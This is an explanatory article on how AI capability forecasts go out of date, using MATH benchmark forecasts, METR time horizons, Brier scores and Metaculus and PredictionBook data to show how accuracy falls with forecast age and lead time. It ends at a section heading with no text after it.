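# How quickly AI forecasts go out of date, and how far to discount old ones

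## What it means for an AI forecast to be old

An AI forecast is a claim, made on a particular date, about what artificial intelligence will be able to do or when it will reach some level of ability. Researchers, companies, professional forecasters and survey respondents all make them, and other people quote them for years. Common advice is to discount any AI forecast more than a year old.

Forecasts of scores on MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems), show where the advice comes from. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the best model they tried solved 6.9% of them. In August 2021, forecasters in a paid contest projected scores of 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and about 52% by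 June 2025. At the end of June 2022, a Google team announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on technical text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, reported that it scored 50.3%.

Forecasters expected it to take almost four years to reach a level that was reached in less than one. In July 2022, writing that "forecasters expect 52% by 2025" would have misled readers, even though the number was quoted correctly, the source was less than a year old, and the forecast date was still three years away.

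### Forecast age and lead time

*Forecast age* is the time since a forecast was made. *Lead time* is the time between when the forecast was made and when the outcome is known. Only the age changes as time passes. On 1 July 2022, the 52% projection was roughly eleven months old and had a lead time of nearly four years.

Someone who made a ten-year forecast yesterday could use everything known by then, so a reader cannot improve on it by catching up with the news. But ten years leave room for discoveries, shortages and changes of method that nobody can list today, and about all a forecaster can do is give a wide range. Someone who made a one-year forecast nine months ago had a much nearer target but knew nothing of the nine months since. A reader can look up where things stand and correct that forecast, or ask the forecaster for a new one.

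AI can change a lot in nine months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists models that did not exist a year earlier, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A forecast can also be older than its date suggests. OpenAI announced its o3 model while one survey about AI progress in 2025 was still open, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, so early and late respondents had different information. The problem is worse for crowd forecasts, because an average published today may include guesses of every age. After Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who commissioned the MATH forecasts, reviewed their second year in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a reader asked him whether some of the crowd's poor accuracy came from entries that forecasters hadn't updated since the year before.

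A newer forecast is not always more accurate. Steinhardt compared his July 2022 forecasts with crowd forecasts made the same day on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and four weeks later on Hypermind, the contest platform. The Hypermind forecasters had more information, including Steinhardt's published numbers, but they did worst on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams. The true score was far outside their range.

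### How forecasters state a forecast, and how others score it

A *probability forecast* gives the chance of each possible outcome instead of naming one. For example, a forecaster might say, "There is a 20% chance that an AI wins this competition by December." For a quantity such as a test score, the forecaster spreads the probability over the possible values. In July 2022 Steinhardt did this for the best MATH score any AI system would reach by 30 June 2023. The actual score, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to anything lower.

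Forecasts of when something will happen are often summarised by their mode or their median, which can differ by years. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades and "never". The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2028. The *median*, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, is the end of 2030. It would be a mistake to call this forecast wrong on 1 January 2029 because the event hadn't happened, since the forecaster gave that outcome a 70% chance. Comparing the person's mode from one year with their median from the next would also suggest that their forecast had moved by two years, even if it hadn't changed.

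To *resolve* a question is to settle it by a stated rule once the outcome is known. Barnett (2021) posted the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* on Metaculus in December 2021. It resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The contest forecasters had projected 52% for a date six months later.

Without a clear rule for judging a forecast, people can keep arguing about whether it came true. In the summer of 2023 a reader pointed Steinhardt to a MATH score of 84.3%, from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Another replied that the Metaculus question had ruled out calculators since early 2022, because a simple script can spoil the test by trying a thousand candidate answers. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The reviewer could only rate it "mostly false", since AI systems are far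 better at some tasks than at others.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "20%" on fifty occasions, about ten of the events occur. Checking this takes many forecasts. *Personal forecasting retrospective* plots 964 forecasts on 139 questions, and the forecaster suspected from the plot that they tended to slightly overestimate how likely events were.

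The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ if the event happens and $(0.2 - 0)^2 = 0.04$ if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. *2025 in AI predictions* also records a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard mathematical questions, during 2025. No OpenAI model did, so that forecast scores 0.36.

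A single bad score proves little. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 20% chance will average 0.16 over the long run, but will score 0.64 on the one in five that happen. Scores from different sources may not be comparable, because one version of the formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every score. The safe comparison is between people who answered the same questions and were scored with the same formula. *Personal forecasting retrospective* reports a score of 0.23 against a median of 0.301 for other forecasters on the same questions, but acknowledges that the gap is a bit inflated because some of the questions were ones on which the crowd already looked badly wrong.

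### Three uses of an old forecast

Whether a forecast's age is a defect depends on what someone wants the forecast for. The imaginary writer of July 2022 used the 52% to plan for an outcome that was still undecided. That use calls for a discount, because the 52% didn't reflect the previous eleven months of relevant events.

Other people use old forecasts to judge a forecaster or a method. Age does no harm for this purpose, and some is necessary, because nobody can score a forecast before it resolves. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving (2023) took 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, found that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, and analysed how accurate the crowd had been at different lead times. Steinhardt scored his reasoning as well as his numbers. In July 2022 he listed the technical improvements he expected to raise the MATH score. A year later he found that he had named most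 of the right ones, but had forgotten that future models would train on more data as well as being larger. Checking the reasoning too is a stricter test than scoring the numbers alone, because a forecaster who gets the right number for the wrong reasons may not get the next one right.

A forecaster's good record is a reason to ask them for a new forecast rather than rely on an old one. A forecast they made two years ago doesn't account for what has been learned since.

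Old forecasts are also evidence of what informed people believed at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, if trends continued, bigger versions of existing models would not solve MATH "in the foreseeable future". A historian wants that sentence unchanged, because adjusting it for later events would destroy its value as evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40% on the MATH benchmark if size were the only thing that changed. Minerva passed 50% in 2022 with about $5.4 \times 10^{11}$, but most of that score came from new methods. PaLM, the general-purpose model of the same size from which the Google team built Minerva, scored 8.8%. Further training on technical text raised the score to 33.6%, and taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 50.3%.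 The claim that size alone would do little therefore held up rather well, and Hendrycks and colleagues had also said that progress would need new methods. A reader who remembered the estimate but forgot its condition would have been badly wrong about 2022.

### Reports of what AI can do now

Statements about what AI can do today go out of date in much the same way as forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they succeeded at 46%. The March figure remains true of March, but a writer who gave it as the current rate in October would have reported half the up-to-date estimate.

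Forecasters use such reports to find the *starting value*, which is the level of a quantity on the day of the forecast, and project from there. A stale report gives a starting value that is too low, and a current one can too if nobody has tested the newest models. The starting value for the MATH contest was 6.9%, and that was still the best published score on MATH in June 2022. Yet davinci-002, a model that OpenAI already offered to the public, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it. A careful forecaster who looked up the record the week before Minerva came out would have started from little more than a third of what an available model could do.

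Many recent forecasts start from a different kind of measurement, the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

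A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean the agent works for two hours or can do anything a person can do in two hours. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Forecasters like the measure because it has risen along a fairly steady exponential curve, which is easy to extend. But equal steps on that curve may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

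Measurements also change after publication. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks and, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published new estimates for many models it had already measured. It later warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks. Its November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster choosing a starting value therefore needs to know which edition of the measurement it comes from, as well as which month.

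### Is one year the right limit?

The one-year rule is based only on the calendar, and the MATH contest gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. At the same time, the same forecasters projected 73.0% for June 2022 on a video recognition benchmark, and the result was 75.3%. That forecast was much more accurate than the MATH one, although both had the same age and lead time.

A limit set in months could itself go out of date, because the pace of progress may also change. In November 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its central estimate, as quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a year was the right limit at the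 old pace, the equivalent is now a little over six months, or four to eight months across that interval. However, the estimate covers only one company, measured on its own index, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Many people revised their forecasts in response to METR's assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the changes but complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many were months overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If he is right, some of those forecasts were out of date well before people revised them, and a few may have been out of date when they were made.

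So it is an open question whether a year is the right limit, for which forecasts it is right, and what should replace the old number. The writer of July 2022 who gave up on 52% still needed a figure for 2025. The answer would have been quite different depending on whether the writer asked the same forecasters again, extended the forecasters' growth rate from the new starting value of 50.3%, or kept their projection and widened the range around it.

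## How new information makes an old forecast less accurate

An old forecast can go wrong because it leaves out what people have learned since. The forecaster may also have used the wrong growth rate, and that error gets bigger every month. If the forecast was about when something will happen, its probabilities change as time passes without the event, even when there is no other news.

### Missing information

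Suppose a forecaster gave an event a probability of $p$ last year and gives it $q$ today. How much accuracy does a reader lose by using $p$ instead of $q$? For a single event with outcome $o$ (1 or 0), the old forecast's Brier score exceeds the new one's by

$$(p-o)^2-(q-o)^2=(p-q)(p+q-2o).$$

Nobody knows $o$ yet. But if the forecaster is calibrated and has forgotten nothing they knew last year, the event will happen in a fraction $q$ of the cases where they move from $p$ to $q$. The average value of $o$ in those cases is therefore $q$, and the average difference is

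$$(p-q)(p+q-2q)=(p-q)^2.$$

Averaging again, over all the revisions the forecaster might have made, gives

$$E[(p-o)^2]-E[(q-o)^2]=E[(p-q)^2].$$

The expected loss from using the old probability is the mean squared revision.

A forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, and news over the next year is equally likely to raise that forecast to 50% or lower it to 10%. Someone who keeps using 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who uses the revised forecast can expect 0.25 if it rose and 0.09 if it fell, which averages 0.17. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 revision.

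Because the loss is the square of the revision, it is only 0.01 for a typical revision of 10 points but 0.16 for one of 40 points. Some forecasters barely change their forecasts for years and then revise them sharply. If one of them revises by 60 points in one year out of nine and not at all in the other eight, a reader who uses year-old forecasts also loses 0.04 on average, all of it in the year of the revision.

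The result is useful because it can be applied before outcomes are known. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2040, but anyone with a record of how much good forecasters have changed their forecasts can estimate how much accuracy is lost by relying on the old ones.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, study forecasters who keep updating a prediction of the same event. They call a sequence of forecasts calibrated if each one gives the right probabilities to someone who knows it and all the earlier ones. The forecaster may ignore some available evidence, as long as each new forecast uses at least the information behind the previous ones. A newer forecast from a different person may not meet this condition. Perhaps last year's forecaster had tried an unreleased AI model, and today's has only read news reports. The old probability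 would then reflect information that the new one lacks, so it would still be useful to a reader.

Sound revisions to a forecast partly cancel, because some go up and others go down. Four quarterly revisions of 10 points each leave a forecast about 20 points from where it started, on a root-mean-square average, so the loss from a year's delay is 0.04 (0.2 squared). If news arrives at a steady pace, the loss grows in proportion to the forecast's age.

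There is a limit to how much less accurate an old forecast can be than an updated one. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a sound forecaster's squared revisions, added up until the outcome is certain, must average $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting probability. In one of their examples, the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, and the squared revisions add up to 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The expected squared error of an old 50% forecast can therefore exceed that of an updated forecast by at most 0.25, and for an old 10% forecast the limit is 0.09.

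Those limits are specific to the Brier score, which treats a move from 1% to 21% like a move from 50% to 70%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, the value of new information is a distance between the old belief and the new one, measured in a way that depends on the rule. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the move from 1% to 21% is worth more than five times as much as the move from 50% to 70%. For someone who cares about events that forecasters used to think very unlikely, the Brier score therefore understates the problem of stale forecasts.

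### Why nobody can predict a sound revision

A forecaster who says 30% today but expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now, because the 30% leaves out something they already believe. A sound forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might give next month, weighted by how likely they are to give each one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

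Age alone therefore gives no reason to raise or lower a sound forecast. A reader who knows only that a forecast is two years old can say that it is probably off, and perhaps by how much, but not whether it is too high or too low. To tell which, the reader needs either the news from those two years or evidence that the forecaster consistently errs in one direction.

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, the economist William Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. He tested a weaker version, in which the information is just the forecaster's own past forecasts. Under this version, successive revisions to a forecast of the same event should be uncorrelated. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation, meaning that forecasters who raised a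 number tended to raise it again the next time.

Forecasters under-react to news, taking it in a bit at a time. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) concluded that forecasters process shocks slowly and that this pattern fits a dislike of large, rapid changes, which look inconsistent.

Under-reaction makes old forecasts worse. Four revisions of 10 points in the same direction add up to 40 points, and the loss is 0.16 instead of 0.04. The formula still works here because its derivation assumed that the new forecast was calibrated and used everything behind the old one, but assumed nothing about the old one's quality. If a forecaster has just moved up by 10 points and tends to follow one rise with another, the reader can go a little further in the same direction without waiting for the next revision.

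AI forecasters may not under-react, however. Augenblick and Rabin analysed a tournament in which more than three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' gain in certainty could justify, which suggests that they gave too much weight to new information or too little to what they already knew. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may explain the disagreement. It found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, they change their forecasts too much in a month of small announcements and too little after a result like Minerva's.

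A run of revisions in one direction does not prove that a forecaster is under-reacting. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If there are three weeks left and the chance of a gaffe is one half each week, his chance of winning starts at 12.5%. It rises to 25%, then 50%, then 100% as he gets through each week without a gaffe. Someone who looked only at this politician might think the forecaster was slow to react. But each revision was correct, and a gaffe would have sent the probability to zero. Detecting under-reaction requires many questions, including those where the gaffe happened.

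A second trap is that the martingale rule applies to probabilities and averages, but not to medians. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a technology arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2040, and that they will find out which tomorrow. Their median today is 2030. Tomorrow it will either stay there or move to 2040, so any change will be to a later date, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. AI forecasters usually report medians, and a drift in one direction is weaker evidence of a mistake in medians than in probabilities.

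### A wrong growth rate

Many AI forecasts assume that some quantity will keep doubling at a fixed rate. If it starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it will be $h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$. If it actually doubles every $d'$ days, the true value divided by the projected value is

$$2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{d'}-\frac{1}{d}\right)}.$$

The elapsed time is in the exponent, so the error compounds.

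For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated from models released since 2019 that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days. At that rate, it would double 1.67 times in the 346 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release and 5 February 2026. A forecaster using these figures would have projected a horizon of 191 minutes, or about 3.2 hours, for that date.

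Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) put the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times the projection. Growth from 60 minutes to that level in 346 days implies a doubling time of about 97 days. At that pace, a projection that assumes a 207-day doubling time falls behind by another factor of two every six months.

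The error looks smaller when measured in dates. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1*, so the best models had already passed the level projected for the following February. The projection was off by six months in date, compared with a factor of nearly four in level. If a target is $n$ doublings away, the forecast date will be wrong by $n(d-d')$ days, so the error grows in proportion to the distance instead of compounding. The same projection put a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, thirteen months after models reached it.

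Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, which projects to 2.7 to 4.2 hours. The result was far outside that range, but the interval describes only how well they had measured the past trend. They warned that their error bars for extrapolated dates left out future changes in the trend. They said most of their uncertainty came from such changes and from doubts about whether the results carry over to real work. They also had a hint that the pace was picking up, since their estimate from 2024 models alone was 143 days and OpenAI's o3 was significantly above the long-run line. But they had low confidence in the recent trend because it depended on just seven models.

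The table shows how much the answer depends on which models are used to fit the trend. Every row starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes. The 2025 estimates come from Kwa and colleagues, and the 2026 estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Models in the trend | Year of estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Projection for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 3.2 hours |
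| 2024 only | 2025 | 143 days | 5.9 times | 5.4 hours |
| Since 2019 | 2026 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 3.4 hours |
| Since 2023 | 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 6.3 hours |
| Since 2024 | 2026 | 89 days | 17 times | 15.0 hours |

A forecaster who trusted the recent trend in 2025 would still have projected less than half the true value, but would have come much closer than one who used the long-run trend. The 89-day estimate overshoots, and nobody could have used it at the time, since METR published it only a week before Opus 4.6 came out. The revised estimate for the whole period since 2019 barely differs from the original. A long average changes slowly when the pace changes, so it looks reliable even as it goes out of date.

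The forecast also depends on which model it starts from. o3 came out in April 2025, less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had a horizon of 121 minutes. Starting from o3, the 207-day doubling time gives 5.4 hours for February 2026, which is too low by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.8. Starting from GPT-5 in August gives 6.6 hours, which is still too low by a factor of 1.8 after only six months. Updating the starting value removes the error that has built up, but a new error will compound from then on if the growth rate is still wrong.

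These comparisons mix figures from before and after a change in METR's method. The horizons of 60, 121 and 214 minutes date from January 2026. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. If GPT-5 lost the full 20%, its horizon would be 171 minutes, a little below the projected 191. On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was also much lower, at 138 minutes, and the first model to pass the projected level was Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The projected date would then be wrong by a little over two months.

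The error in the level is harder to explain away. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still more than twice the projection. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, but even half of the measured 12 hours is nearly twice the projected 3.2 hours. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't account for the gap either, because all of these horizons are longer. In January 2026, before anyone had measured Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reported that horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, while a 207-day doubling time would give a factor of 2.5.

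A mistaken growth rate also affects other forecasts that depend on it. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts, uses the time horizon to estimate when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Over two years, the horizon grows 21-fold with a doubling time of 5.5 months and 64-fold with one of 4 months. These revisions were one of several reasons both forecasters moved their median dates for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier.

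### Time passing without the event

Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event happening by date $t$, and let $T$ be the date when it actually happens. If it has not happened by some earlier date $s$, the probability that it happens by $t$ becomes

$$P(T\le t \mid T>s)=\frac{F(t)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}.$$

Suppose someone forecast a 10% chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at nearly all work) by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 in ten and between 2027 and 2040 in another forty. If 2026 ends without AGI, the first ten are no longer possible, and AGI arrives by the end of 2040 in forty of the remaining ninety, so the chance falls from 50% to about 44%.

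The median also moves. It is now the date by which the forecaster originally gave the event a 55% chance, because half of the ninety remaining futures have had the event by then. If that date was 2045, the median has moved five years later only because the event hasn't happened yet.

The expected revision was zero, even though the probability was 90% likely to drift down to 44.4%. There was also a 10% chance that it would jump to 100%, and $0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 44.4\%$ comes to 50%, the original forecast. The mean squared revision is about 0.028, and nine-tenths of that comes from the jump. A reader who forgets to adjust for a few quiet years usually loses very little accuracy.

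The loss is bigger for a forecaster who expected the event soon. The imaginary forecaster in the previous section, whose most likely year was 2028, gave a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030. If nothing has happened by 1 January 2029, the chance by the end of 2030 falls to 20/70, or 29%. Quoting the original 50% would then be a serious mistake, although the forecast may have been reasonable when it was made.

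How quickly the probability falls depends on when the forecaster expected the event to happen. The blog post *Decay Functions* contrasts a negotiation over the US debt ceiling with a ceasefire. In the negotiation, both sides hold out until the deadline. If the chance of a deal within the year is 70%, and only a tenth of that is assigned to the first eleven months, the formula still gives 68% after eleven months with no deal. A ceasefire is most likely to collapse in its first days or weeks. The post starts with a 40% chance of collapse within a year and suggests that six quiet months might reduce it to 10% or lower. For the formula to give 10%, the forecaster must have assigned about 33 of the original 40 percentage points to the first six months.

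A constant risk is an intermediate case. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year until it happens. The chance that it happens within ten years is 40% at the start. After five years without it, the chance that it happens by the original date is 23%, but the chance that it happens within the *next* ten years is still 40%. Anyone who repeats an old forecast that something is "ten years away" therefore needs to convert it to a date, then ask whether the forecaster meant that date or the length of the wait.

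A forecaster can learn from a quiet period which of their theories is more likely to be right. The 10% chance of AGI by 2026 might come from a fast theory, under which the chance is 50%, and a slow theory, under which AGI can't happen that early, if the forecaster thinks the fast theory is 20% likely to be right. If 2026 ends without AGI, that 20% falls to 11%. The formula already accounts for this if the forecaster's original probabilities did.

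The formula leaves out any other news, and people who follow AI usually have some. After the quiet period, the odds of AGI by 2040 are 40 to 50. Suppose progress in those years was also faster than the forecaster expected, and that this was twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2040 than if it doesn't. The odds become 80 to 50, a probability of 62%. This is higher than the original 50%, even though AGI hasn't arrived and there is less time left.

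## How accuracy changes with lead time

Long-range forecasts should be less accurate than short-range ones, but large collections of resolved forecasts hardly show this unless the comparison is between forecasts of the same question.

### Why long-range forecasts can look as good as short-range ones

niplav (2022), in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, scored forecasts from two websites where hobbyists predict events. About 44,000 came from PredictionBook, where any user can post a question and any user can settle it. Another 48,000 or so came from Metaculus, where moderators settle questions by written rules. The Metaculus figures are not individual forecasts but snapshots of the crowd's median, at most 101 for each of 557 questions. Neighbouring snapshots are often nearly identical, so the sample is much less informative than its size suggests.

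niplav first ignored which question each forecast belonged to, and simply compared lead times with Brier scores. On Metaculus, an extra year of lead time made the score worse by about 0.005, when a typical score was 0.17. On PredictionBook, an extra year made the score *better* by about 0.003. niplav then gave each question a single average score, and compared questions that took a long time to resolve with questions that resolved quickly. The slower questions had slightly better scores on PredictionBook, and there was no detectable difference on Metaculus. Only when niplav compared earlier and later forecasts of the same question did both sites show the expected result, with later forecasts generally more accurate.

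These findings are compatible. Suppose a site has two kinds of question. Some are about close elections, and forecasters average 0.25 a month before the vote and 0.15 the day before. Others are about unlikely events, such as a country leaving an alliance within three years. Nearly everyone says 5% on these, and the average score is 0.05 three years ahead and 0.02 a month ahead. Forecasters get better at both kinds as the date approaches. But the pooled average is 0.05 at three years, when only the second kind has forecasts, and 0.135 at one month, when both do. Someone who looks only at the pooled scores may conclude that people forecast more accurately three years ahead than one month ahead.

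A trend that holds within every group can vanish or reverse in the combined data, which statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. niplav suspects this explains much of the PredictionBook result. On Metaculus, questions with long lifespans resolve "yes" less often, which makes a good score easier to get. A forecaster who knows only that 10% of events happen can say 10% every time and score 0.09.

So the effect of lead time can be isolated only by comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question. This is also the right comparison for a reader who has an old forecast and must choose between it and a newer one of the same event. Whether questions about 2035 are easier than questions about next month doesn't affect that choice.

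The direction of the effect within questions is clear, but its size isn't. niplav fitted a straight line to each question and averaged the slopes, finding that Brier scores worsened by about 0.003 per day of lead time on Metaculus and 0.0025 on PredictionBook (after dropping questions with fewer than ten forecasts). Over a year, the Metaculus rate would add about 1.1 to the score, which is impossible because a Brier score can't exceed 1. niplav thinks fitting straight lines caused this problem. Averaging the slopes also gives short questions a lot of weight, because an improvement from 0.25 to 0 over ten days is a hundred times steeper than the same improvement over a thousand days.

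Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher who had found a serious error in an earlier version of the study, suggested another approach in a reply. He subtracted each question's average score from the score of every forecast on it, which compared each forecast with others on the same question. With this method, forecasts made further ahead did worse on both sites. The result was statistically significant, but the correlation was very small. The method probably understates the effect, because Sempere adjusted the scores, but not the lead times, for differences between questions.

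niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than saying 50% every time. For Metaculus, one type of curve gave 3.6 years and another gave 75 days, although both fitted the data about equally well. For PredictionBook the answers were 18 years and less than a day. Nobody should quote any of these as the limit of foresight. The data had little to say about long lead times anyway, since half the forecasts on each site had lead times of about four months or less, and fewer than a quarter had more than a year.

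### A growing bias towards expecting events to happen

In a follow-up for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Charles Dillon extracted 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook and sorted them by lead time. The average Brier score improved from 0.162 for lead times under a year to 0.140 for those over five years. Dillon also calculated the score forecasters would have got if all their probabilities had been right, which improved by almost as much, from 0.138 to 0.118. This was because long-range forecasts were more often close to 0% or 100%, as one would expect if the questions were easier.

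Dillon found that forecasters on both sites tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, more so at longer lead times, a bias that didn't show up in the Brier scores. To measure it on PredictionBook, he took people with at least 25 forecasts and fitted a correction to half of their data. The correction lowers a 70% forecast to 64% for lead times under a year, and to 49% for lead times over five years.

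These corrections are only a rough guide. When Dillon applied them to the other half of the data, the long-range forecasts still weren't well calibrated. The five-year formula also turns a forecast of 10% into a negative probability. Dillon thought the exercise showed little more than the direction of the error.

The bias grew even though the scores improved. This can happen because most long-range forecasts on PredictionBook were low, and overestimating the chance of an unlikely event adds little to the Brier score. For example, someone who gives a 20% chance to events that happen 10% of the time gets an average score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.16 they would get if the events happened 20% of the time. A reader who sees only the scores could therefore miss an error that matters a great deal to anyone relying on the probabilities.

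Dillon's tentative explanation is that people neglect base rates. Most PredictionBook questions are about whether a particular event will happen, and forecasters may be reluctant to give a plausible event a very low probability when it still has years to occur.

Forecasts about AI show some evidence of the same bias. By July 2021, Metaculus had resolved 41 questions asking whether an AI development would happen by a certain date. The crowd's median forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of so few would be only about 2.5%. They weren't independent, because a slow year for AI affects many questions at once, and this makes the evidence weaker. The questions were also short-range, with a median length of 77 days.

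### Very few questions have long lead times

In early 2023, Metaculus had 1,710 resolved yes-or-no questions that it could score at the time of resolution. Only eight of them had a forecast from five years earlier.

The table gives Brier scores at that time for two ways of combining the same people's forecasts. The *Community Prediction* is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The *Metaculus Prediction* gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result further from 50%, because averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious.

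| Time before resolution | Questions on all topics | Community score, all topics | AI questions | Community score, AI | Metaculus Prediction score, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
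| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | none | – | – |

Across all topics, the community's score gets worse over the first year, improves slightly at three years, and is very poor at five. The five-year score is weak evidence because it comes from only eight questions, so a single one on which the community gave 90% to the wrong answer adds 0.10 to the average.

The rows also cover different questions, because the one-year row leaves out any question that lasted less than a year. The same problem affects niplav's comparison between questions.

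For AI, the community's score gets steadily worse as lead time increases, and a year ahead it is no better than always saying 50%. But the Metaculus Prediction's score is better a year ahead than at resolution. Both scores come from the same forecasters answering the same 13 questions, which are too few to show how fast AI forecasts lose accuracy.

### Are the crowd's AI forecasts close to chance?

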